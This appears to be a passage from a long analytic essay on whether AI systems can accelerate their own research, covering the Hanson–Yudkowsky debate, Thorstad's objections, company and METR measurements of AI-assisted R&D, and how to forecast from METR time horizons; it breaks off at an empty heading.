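Hanson first asked Yudkowsky whether his theory matched old growth curves. Matching past data is the weakest kind of test, because the theorist already knows the data and can adjust the theory until it fits. A good fit may also leave most of a theory untested. Yudkowsky's example was a theory of economic growth in which people find new ideas by combining old ones three at a time. With 100 old ideas there are 161,700 combinations to try, and with 1,000 there are about 166 million. But the theory's fit depends only on there being more combinations than people can explore. Any other theory with a surplus of ideas would fit just as well, so the fit is no evidence that people combine ideas in threes.

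A second approach is to test the parts of a theory separately, as Kremer did when he compared regions that the sea had cut off from each other. Yudkowsky tried something similar for intelligence. He inferred that evolution had not run into steeply diminishing returns, because a human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and seems to have much the same structure. Hanson answered that a factor of four was far from enough to show this. Testing parts separately at least gave them the same evidence to discuss, but parts that work separately may combine in unexpected ways.

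Predicting a result in advance is the most demanding test, because the forecaster cannot adjust the theory to fit it. Moore passed this test in 1975. For an idea about a sudden change, however, the decisive prediction may come true only when it is too late to act on it. People who hold such ideas need to make smaller, earlier predictions from the same assumptions.

### Economic models and algorithms in new settings

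Yudkowsky's preference for reasoning from causes over extrapolating curves rests on the general claim that a theory of how something works will hold up better in a new setting than a pattern in the data will. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this claim on choices about money in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*.

They collected data on 44 groups of people from 14 earlier papers. The people had considered lotteries with two possible prizes and stated the guaranteed sum they valued as much as each lottery. The team compared two economic theories with two general-purpose algorithms. Expected utility theory assumes that people weigh the value of each prize by its probability, and cumulative prospect theory also allows them to distort the probabilities. The algorithms, a random forest and a kernel regression, fit patterns in the data without any theory of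 choice.

Within a single group, the algorithms did slightly better. Each predicted held-out answers more accurately than both theories in 38 of the 44 groups. On average, prospect theory's errors were 6 percent larger than the random forest's, and expected utility theory's were 21 percent larger.

The team then fitted each method to one group and used it to predict another, for all 1,892 ordered pairs of groups. This time the theories did better than the algorithms. For each method, the team calculated a range that should contain the error in a new group 86 percent of the time. The ranges overlapped, but the upper end was roughly twice as high for the algorithms, so their errors were much larger when they predicted badly.

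Andrews and colleagues checked whether the algorithms had learned quirks of the first group, using data from 30 countries where people had answered questions about almost exactly the same lotteries. The theories and the algorithms had nearly the same errors, so the algorithms coped well with new people. But they coped badly with new questions. When the team fitted each method to one lottery and predicted the answers to another, the theories' advantage was even larger than before.

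For example, suppose a person values an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. A decision tree trained only on this answer predicts $3 for every lottery. Expected utility theory uses the answer to estimate how much the person dislikes risk. For a lottery with a one-in-ten chance of $20 and $10 otherwise, it predicts about $10.80. If the true answer is $11, the theory is off by about $0.20 and the tree by $8.

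This supports Yudkowsky's view that knowing how something works helps most when conditions move outside the range of past data. But it also supports Hanson, because economists had tested both theories for decades before anyone applied them to these groups, and the team included no newly invented theory.

The settings also differed far less than human researchers differ from AI systems. The 86 percent guarantee assumes that the new group comes from the same population of groups as the old ones. The team derived a weaker guarantee for cases where it does not. If any kind of group could be up to five times as common or as rare among future cases as among past ones, their formula guarantees only 56 percent, even with a wider range of errors. At a factor of ten, it guarantees 27 percent. If the new case is of a kind that could never have appeared in the past data, no finite factor is large enough,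 so there is no guarantee.

### How the 2008 predictions turned out

Hanson and Yudkowsky made some predictions in their debate that people can now check. The table gives five on which they clearly disagreed.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Leading AI systems do not rely on it |
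| Will simulated human brains or AI programs come first? | Probably brains | Probably programs | Programs are far ahead |
| Will AI systems be able to reuse what others have learned? | Increasingly | Only with great difficulty | Developers often reuse trained networks, but merging separately trained language models is hard |
| Will better methods spread from one AI project to others? | Yes | Mostly not | Yes, and many projects use the same basic design |
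| Does human-level AI need much more computing power than a desktop computer of 2008? | Computing power matters a great deal | Probably not | Developers of leading systems use vastly more |

Hanson wins three to two on a simple count. Someone guessing by coin toss would get at least three of the five right half the time, so this score is no evidence of skill. Some readers would instead give the third question to Yudkowsky, because developers still train most large systems from scratch, and that would reverse the result.

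Other predictions were too vague to score. Hanson stressed humanity's accumulated knowledge, while Yudkowsky thought a well-designed AI could do without much of it. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games, which Yudkowsky counted in his favour. Hanson replied that he had always allowed for fast progress in narrow tasks. Large language models later learned from enormous amounts of human writing, which fits Hanson's view better.

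It is more useful to compare how they reached their predictions. Hanson used a well-tested theory from economics that new technologies usually start with many incompatible designs and then settle on a few, after which people can share improvements. He correctly predicted that AI methods would spread. Yudkowsky extrapolated from the state of the field in 2008, when AI designs varied widely, and expected the barriers between them to persist. But Hanson's support for Cyc shows that he did not always rely on ideas with a good record, and a couple of successes cannot establish a general rule.

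None of the five questions directly tests the main disagreement, which is whether AI research will accelerate once AI systems do most of it. The spread of methods matters for whether one project could get far ahead of the others, and the need for computing power matters for how quickly it could.

### Thorstad's case for doubt

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more recent argument in the spirit of Hanson's. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) rejects the strong hypothesis that machine intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating pace until it is hundreds of times greater than ours, or more. He gives five reasons for doubt.

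He first argues that such growth would be extraordinary, so people who expect it need very strong evidence. This is reasonable, but how extraordinary it seems depends on the comparison. It looks unprecedented next to two centuries of economic growth, but less so next to the origin of life. Choosing a starting probability therefore raises the same dispute over which cases are similar.

Thorstad's second reason is that discoveries get harder. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty new US-approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problem, not the researchers, so machines will face it too. In the growth law, that means β is above zero. But the drug figures can't show whether β exceeds λκ, because they don't measure how much a better AI system adds to research.

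Any step that machines can't speed up will limit how fast the whole process can go, as in the 100-hour project. Transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new factories cost billions of dollars. These facts make endless growth impossible and sudden growth in hardware unlikely, but we can't tell from them how much better AI software could become on existing chips before it reaches a limit.

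Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey of chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the search for oil, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains. The number of transistors in the best chips rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. The objections to Felten's argument from chess ratings apply to this argument too.

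Thorstad also examines the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument for rapid growth, which treats AI's rate of improvement as the effort going into it divided by the difficulty of improving it. Bostrom suggests, for example, that once someone has simulated a human brain, engineers could quickly make the simulation more efficient. Thorstad accepts that early improvements might be fast, but sees no reason to think they would be large and lasting enough to produce an explosion. Bostrom's example is the kind of plausible story that Hanson says people can invent too easily.

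Together, these objections are a good reason not to be confident of an explosion, but a weaker reason to expect the old trend to continue, since that forecast also depends on untested assumptions about what happens when machines take over research. Thorstad distinguishes the claim he is criticizing from more modest economic claims, which he considers highly contentious but worth taking seriously. All five of his reasons are compatible with AI research speeding up tenfold and then hitting a bottleneck.

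## How strong the feedback is in AI research

As with chips, weak and strong feedback can produce the same curve of AI progress, so researchers can't use the past curve to estimate how much AI speeds up AI research. Thorstad's objections can't replace that estimate either. Researchers have therefore begun to measure the feedback loop directly.

AI systems write code, run experiments and propose ideas, which adds to the total research effort. That research yields better algorithms, which make the next AI system more capable. The strengths of these steps multiply to give the strength of the feedback, so a large gain at one step may be almost entirely lost at the next. For example, if programmers get five times as much code from AI but the company's chips are already in constant use, most of the experiments that use the new code will have to wait.

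### Anthropic's figures along the loop

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which develops the AI system Claude. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, up from a few percent before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The company counts lines that went into its production software and that it can trace to Claude. The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

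The two figures suggest that most of Claude's code adds to what people used to write rather than replacing it. If the total rose eightfold and Claude wrote 80 percent of it, the remaining 20 percent is still 1.6 times the old total, although other software generated some of those lines.

The additional code is probably worth less per line. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Anthropic lists this as work that would not have happened without Claude, so the four years, like the 12,000 engineer-years for a chip in the ITRS figures, overstate what the company saved.

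Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March 2026 it asked 130 people in its research teams how much they produced with a model called Mythos Preview, compared with no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

Research as a whole sped up less than that. In August 2026, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

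The gain shrinks from eightfold in code to about fourfold in people's output and less than twofold in research. The three figures are from different months, but the lowest is the most recent. One likely reason is that people's work is only part of what research requires. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. If each input contributes in proportion to its cost, making people four times as productive multiplies research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. Anthropic has also run into bottlenecks. People can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and employees have far more new ideas than the company can pursue.

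In September 2026, Anthropic added a measure of how much of its AI research and development Claude does, the R&D Automation Index, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the index's scale, which comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. At level AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, the highest level, no person takes part. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development at AL4 rose from less than 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent by August. More than 90 percent was then at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

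These shares do not translate directly into speed. If 26 percent of the work took no human time and the rest went on as before, people could get through 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as much work. The real effect could be larger, because AI also speeds up tasks at AL3, or smaller, because supervision takes time. Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risk.

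### Doing experiments and choosing them

Claude does best on research tasks with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the program run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program run about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original program is and does not carry over to real training.

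In a more open-ended test, AI agents investigated whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share they closed of the gap between the weaker model's performance and that of the stronger model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

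Anthropic also tested Claude's research judgment. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which was told how the session had ended, compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion better 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 percent of the time.

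Nobody knows in advance which kind of moment they face. If the two kinds were equally common, Mythos Preview's suggestion would win about 42 percent of the time. Anthropic chose the 129 moments because the researchers had made mistakes in them, so the improvement within six months is clearer evidence than the comparison with people.

OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that it had built an automated research intern, a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart of the daily cost of coding agents for the company's median researcher. He describes the cost as rising from near zero in February 2026 to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. At 250 working days a year, $600 a day comes to $150,000 a year per researcher. The chart shows that OpenAI considers the agents worth a lot of money, but it doesn't measure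 how much research they add.

### Measurements from outside the companies

People who work with AI tools can badly misjudge how much time they save. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI.

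Believing that work took 20 percent less time when it took 19 percent longer is an error of a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's researchers overestimated their gain by the same factor, their output rose about 2.7-fold instead of fourfold. This is only an illustration, since Anthropic's researchers used much better tools and did different work.

The trial is out of date as a measure of what AI can do. METR later repeated it with newer tools, but many programmers withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI, which distorted the comparison. METR thought AI had probably begun to speed programmers up but could not reliably say by how much. In a METR survey from May 2026, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers put their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times, well below the answers from Anthropic.

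Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR objected that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. It also criticized the report for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before AI automates all of it.

A public contest gives a measure that does not depend on anyone's impressions. Participants try to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times as fast. METR interviewed two of the most active participants and also asked an AI model to estimate how much work each improvement took. Both methods gave about 16 hours of human work for each 1 percent gain in speed, and the participants had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. A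 33-fold gain equals about 350 compounded gains of 1 percent, so at that rate it took about 5,600 hours, or almost three years of full-time work by one person.

METR then had six AI models work independently, with a budget of up to $10,000, on a version that people had already optimized heavily. At $150 an hour, $10,000 of work by human participants would yield a gain of about 4 percent. So far AI agents have made only small contributions to the contest. Their speed-ups in Anthropic's test were much larger, probably in part because the starting program had far more room for improvement.

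Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. If the robot quickly strips the lower branches but can't reach the upper ones, the harvest jumps once, and people then pick the remaining apples no faster than before. Some algorithms have little room for improvement in any case. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity and so can become at most twice as fast.

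### How much progress research effort buys

Even a large increase in research effort does little if progress quickly becomes harder. The returns to research, λ/β in the growth law, are the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when effort rises by 1 percent and stays there. If progress has been steady, this ratio equals the growth rate of algorithms divided by the growth rate of research effort. For chips the ratio was about 5, so a feedback strength κ just above 0.2 would have been enough for hyperbolic growth.

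For AI, Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate by Epoch researchers that the computing power needed to train a system of a given capability falls to a third of its previous level every year. The leading companies' staff and the supply of AI chips have also roughly tripled every year, so λ/β is ln 3/ln 3, or 1. AI research would therefore need a κ above 1, which is about five times as much feedback as chips would need.

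Other estimates of algorithmic progress change this result considerably. In the table, research effort still triples every year. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text.

| What the estimate covers | Computing power needed falls each year by a factor of | λ/β | κ needed for hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
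| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5 | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| Pretraining, the estimate used here | 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All of training, lower estimate | 3.5 | 1.14 | 0.88 |
| All of training, higher estimate | 10 | 2.1 | 0.48 |

The wide range reflects how hard it is to observe algorithmic progress. Researchers usually calculate it as the improvement left after subtracting the effect of larger training runs, so any error in the estimated size of those runs carries over into the result. Outsiders have only uncertain estimates of the computing power used to train models since 2024. Part of the progress may also come from better training data, and some ways of improving data, such as filtering out poor text, probably help only once.

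The figures for research effort are no better. Companies' staff totals include people who do no research, and outsiders don't know exactly how the companies divide their spending between people, experiments and AI agents. The method also assumes steady growth, which would end if AI started to speed up its own development.

Two earlier studies used the history of software to estimate returns, one by Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI in 2024 and the other by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson at the research group Forethought in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues report that neither found that software progress could accelerate without growing research effort or a further feedback loop, such as AI doing the research.

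### Fifteen percent per point

Cunningham and colleagues split κ into two links to find out whether it exceeds 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one score.

The better-known link leads from algorithms to capability. Past models gained about 6.5 ECI points whenever the computing power for training rose by a factor of e, or 2.7. If better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power, the condition for acceleration becomes

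1 × 6.5 × (proportional rise in research effort per ECI point) > 1

where the first number is λ/β. Research effort has to rise by more than about 15 percent for each ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make research at Anthropic about 15 percent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual rise by comparing models over a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That model was released with Claude Code in February 2025, when AI did not yet clearly save programmers any time. If AI made researchers four times as productive over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff believed, each point added 9 percent (4^(1/16) − 1) to their productivity, and κ is about 0.56, well short of 1. If they became only twice as productive, each point added 4.4 percent, and κ is 0.28.

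They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating without more people and chips, but that it seems to be getting stronger. The first part of this conclusion depends on λ/β being close to 1. At the highest estimate of λ/β in the table, a κ of 0.48 would be enough to keep progress accelerating, and even 0.56 is above that.

An average over 16 points may also hide a recent increase. If the first ten points had made no difference to research and the last six had brought the whole fourfold gain, each of those six would have added 26 percent, far above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect later points to matter more, noting that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, when language models were of little practical use.

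Two of the economists, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, discuss these limits in a research note for METR (2026). They call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the effect of capability on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the loop. They give several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

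The paper also describes a second way to estimate this link, based on research spending. Earlier studies imply that one more ECI point has the same effect as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of an AI researcher. Multiplying that percentage by the share of research spending that goes to running such AI systems gives the effect on total research effort. Even at 30 percent, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running them for each point to increase total research effort by 15 percent.

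No company publishes that share, but it seems to be rising fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1 percent or less. If AI labour made up 1 percent of total spending, each ECI point would have added at most 0.3 percent to research effort, far less than the 9 percent from the staff survey. The spending method assumes that companies already buy as much AI labour as is worth its price, and growth this fast suggests that OpenAI had been buying too little.

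### Whether experiments need more computing power

AI researchers may also run out of chips to test their ideas on. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into the final training of its models. Most of the rest went into experiments. If AI multiplies the number of researchers while the number of chips stays the same, how much research speeds up depends on how well more thinking can replace more experiments.

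Economists define the elasticity of substitution, σ, as the percentage by which companies raise the amount of computing power per researcher when computing power becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to researchers. If its relative price halves and σ is 2, companies use four times as much computing power per researcher. If σ is 0.5, they use about 1.4 times as much, and if σ is 0, the amount per researcher does not change.

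A standard formula uses the same σ to calculate research effort R from the amount of research labour L and of computing power for experiments E:

R = (½ L^ρ + ½ E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When both inputs are 1, research effort is also 1. The table shows how research effort changes when AI multiplies research labour and computing power stays the same.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times |
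|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 |

If σ is 0.5, research effort can at most double, however many AI researchers the company runs. As their number grows, κ falls towards zero, and an acceleration based on software alone soon ends. If σ is 2, the shortage of chips slows research down but doesn't limit how far research effort can grow.

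Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how the mix of researchers and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed with relative prices between 2014 and 2024. In their basic model, σ was well above 1. When they accounted for leading models becoming much larger, it was close to 0.

The same history can lead to opposite results, depending on whether σ is measured in computing power or in tests of ideas. Suppose wages stay constant, the price of computing power halves and a company responds by using five times as much of it per researcher. That implies a σ of ln 5/ln 2, or 2.3. But if testing an idea on a model of the leading size now takes ten times as much computing power, each test costs five times as much, and the company runs half as many per researcher. Measured in tests, σ is ln 2/ln 5,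 or 0.43.

The first measure is the right one if small experiments are enough, and the second is right if researchers have to test their ideas on models as large as the leading ones. Small experiments were not enough for the AI agents' method, which worked in a small study but did not carry over cleanly to Anthropic's production models. The estimates in the earlier table also suggest that researchers may need to test on large models, since algorithms improved faster for the largest models than for small ones.

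Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals T times the smaller of A and T, where A is algorithms and T is the computing power used in training. If T is 100, improving A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Improving A further, even to 1,000, adds nothing until the company has more computing power.

Another possible, more hopeful explanation for faster progress at large scale is that companies expected to have ever more chips, so they looked for algorithms that work well on large models. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers might look for algorithms that get more out of existing chips, and past data would be little help in predicting how well they would do.

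A laboratory could measure this directly by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing power. Because that is expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If managers expected little from either increase alone but a lot from the two together, σ would probably be low. Their answers would be open to the same errors as staff surveys, but companies could collect them within days.

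### Feedback through revenue

A shortage of chips matters less if revenue from better AI can pay for more of them. In the fuller model by Cunningham and colleagues, this economic feedback adds to the research feedback, so the total can pass the threshold even if research feedback alone does not. If κ is 0.56, λ/β is 1 and two thirds of the research budget goes to computing power, then by their formula one more ECI point would have to raise the company's budget by only about 4 percent for growth to accelerate.

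That seems within reach for companies whose revenue has been growing about threefold a year. But investors fund much of their spending, and they respond to expectations as well as revenue. Nobody has measured how much of the growth in budgets is due to better AI. This loop is also slower than the one through algorithms, because chips and data centres take time to build. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

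Whether revenue keeps pace depends on which capabilities improve. AI might get much better at tasks where a program can check the result, such as making training code faster, without getting much better at most of the work that customers pay for. Algorithmic progress could then accelerate with little effect on the economy. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, but that it could still become broad, for example if AI found a way for later systems to learn from far fewer examples.

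### METR's review of Anthropic's internal data

The companies hold much of the missing evidence. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to a private version of its August risk report and to extensive other unpublished data. METR released two documents on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold at the time.

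The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), deals with the acceleration itself. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore can't use the removed evidence to improve the estimate of κ. According to METR, much of it also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about what it showed overall.

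## How to forecast when AI may change its own trend

People outside the AI companies can't see most of the evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research, so they mostly forecast from public measures of what AI systems can do. They can extend the measured trend, fit an accelerating curve, or model the causes of progress, including AI's effect on AI research. These methods give nearly the same forecasts for the next year, but the forecasts soon diverge after that.

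### METR's time horizons

The best-known series comes from METR, which expresses an AI system's ability as the length of the tasks it can do. METR uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score. The length of a task is the typical time that skilled people need to complete it, or an estimate if METR has no reliable human times. AI systems then attempt each task several times, and METR fits a curve to each system's results:

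chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, and METR estimates h and b separately for each system. If t equals h, the chance of success is 50 percent, so METR calls h the 50 percent time horizon. The exponent b determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon of only about 70 minutes, according to figures from METR's data file reported in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. These values imply that b is about 0.6.

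A system with a 12-hour horizon usually works for much less than 12 hours. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and AI systems are usually several times faster on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR also compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer, because someone who already knows a project would need less time. Horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. For operating a computer by looking at the screen, they are 40 to 100 times shorter, according to METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026).

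To extend the trend, a forecaster must first decide where it starts. The table uses the doubling times in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The last column shows how long a 12-hour horizon would take to reach 167 hours, or one month of human work.

| Systems released since | Doubling time | Growth per year | From 12 hours to one month of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 2.0 years |
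| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 1.4 years |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 0.9 years |

If the process has changed, the most recent data are the most relevant, but they contain the fewest systems. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* argues that the trend is visible over several years but not over shorter periods. Its example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months after GPT-4 and was obviously more capable, even though METR's error intervals for the two overlap substantially.

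### Why the newest values are unreliable

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a system fails half the time, METR needs many tasks near that length, and it has few long ones. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just five of those. None takes more than 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the set of tasks nearly saturated.

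With so few long tasks, the result depends heavily on the fitted curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives an example with Opus 4.6, which occasionally fails very easy tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve fall more slowly, so it reached 50 percent at a longer task length.

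The next table shows how other changes affect the 50 percent horizons of recent systems.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|
| Correcting a mistake in the fitting, March 2026 | Up to 20% lower |
| Using other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, little change for most others |
| Counting no task as longer than 8 hours | 10 to 15% lower |
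| Allowing for errors in the task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |

All of these changes lower the newest values, so METR's estimates for the leading systems are more likely to be too high than too low. But METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of error, often a factor of two in each direction. For Opus 4.6, the 95 percent interval runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

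The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates how hard each task is for AI systems from the systems' results, instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It finds that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. A system therefore needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

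Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted the systems' estimated ability instead of their horizons and rescaled it, the result was almost identical to METR's series. The series may therefore measure ability well even where it measures time poorly. But nobody knows whether this relation will stay regular for tasks longer than METR's current ones.

### Epoch's index and the break in 2024

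The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Cunningham and colleagues used to estimate feedback, does not depend on how long tasks take people. It estimates the ability of AI systems and the difficulty of tests together, so passing a test counts for more if few systems can pass it. As Nguyen and Fithian note, the score is harder to interpret than a time horizon. A gain of ten points does not correspond to any particular amount of human work.

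Epoch reported that the best score grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. METR's shorter doubling times for recent years suggest a similar speedup.

One possible cause is the arrival of reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first widely known one, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after Epoch's break, but a break date estimated from noisy scores could easily be off by that much. If reasoning models caused the change, progress could slow once developers have made the easier improvements to the method.

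Spending is closely related, because developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. If a company raises the share of its training compute that goes to reinforcement learning from 1 to 50 percent, that compute grows 50-fold without a larger total budget, but the share can then double only once more. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027 for this reason.

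Part of the apparent speed-up comes from changes in the tests. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the estimated horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. The revision shortened the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, although the AI systems had not changed. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the leading systems' horizons were in 2025. Because the topics of these tasks are public, a company could train its systems on similar tasks, even by accident.

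The remaining possible cause is help from AI itself, which fits the timing worst. In early 2025, almost a year after the break, AI tools still made the experienced programmers in METR's trial slower. Help from AI may matter for progress in 2026, but it probably did not cause the break in April 2024.

The shape of the trend since then also suggests a one-time change. If feedback were making research faster and faster, the index should gain more points each year. Epoch's later data, up to September 2026, instead show a gain of about 14 points a year since September 2024. This is only weak evidence against acceleration, because the index has no natural unit, and a line that is straight on one scale can be curved on another.

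### How long an acceleration can stay hidden

Suppose that the time horizon doubles in 4 months and that each further doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The first n doublings then take

4 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months

which approaches 40 months however large n becomes. The table compares this accelerating curve with a plain exponential that keeps doubling every 4 months.

| Months | Growth with constant doublings | Growth with shrinking doublings | Ratio |
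|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.8-fold | 2.9-fold | 1.03 |
| 12 | 8-fold | 10-fold | 1.3 |
| 18 | 23-fold | 51-fold | 2.3 |
| 24 | 64-fold | 415-fold | 6.5 |
| 30 | 181-fold | 9,100-fold | 50 |
| 40 | 1,024-fold | no finite value | none |

In METR's January 2026 data, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 extends from about half the central estimate to 2.3 times it. A 1.3-fold gap after one year would fall within that interval, and the gap would just reach the upper end after 18 months. For Opus 4.6, the upper end is five times the central estimate, so the gap would pass it only towards the end of the second year.

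Comparing systems with each other is somewhat easier, because an error in the tasks tends to shift all their horizons in the same direction. But the forecaster in this example also has the unrealistic advantage of knowing that the original doubling time was exactly 4 months. Someone who fits a new exponential to the two years of accelerating data gets a doubling time of about 2.8 months. The data never differ from that fitted line by more than a factor of 1.7, so the acceleration looks like steady growth that is faster than people had thought.

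Starting from 12 hours, the horizon on the accelerating curve would be about 125 hours after one year and 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of human work, after two years. METR's current tasks can't measure horizons that long. Unless METR or someone else builds much longer tasks, the series will stop being informative before the two curves separate.

### Fitting a curve that accelerates

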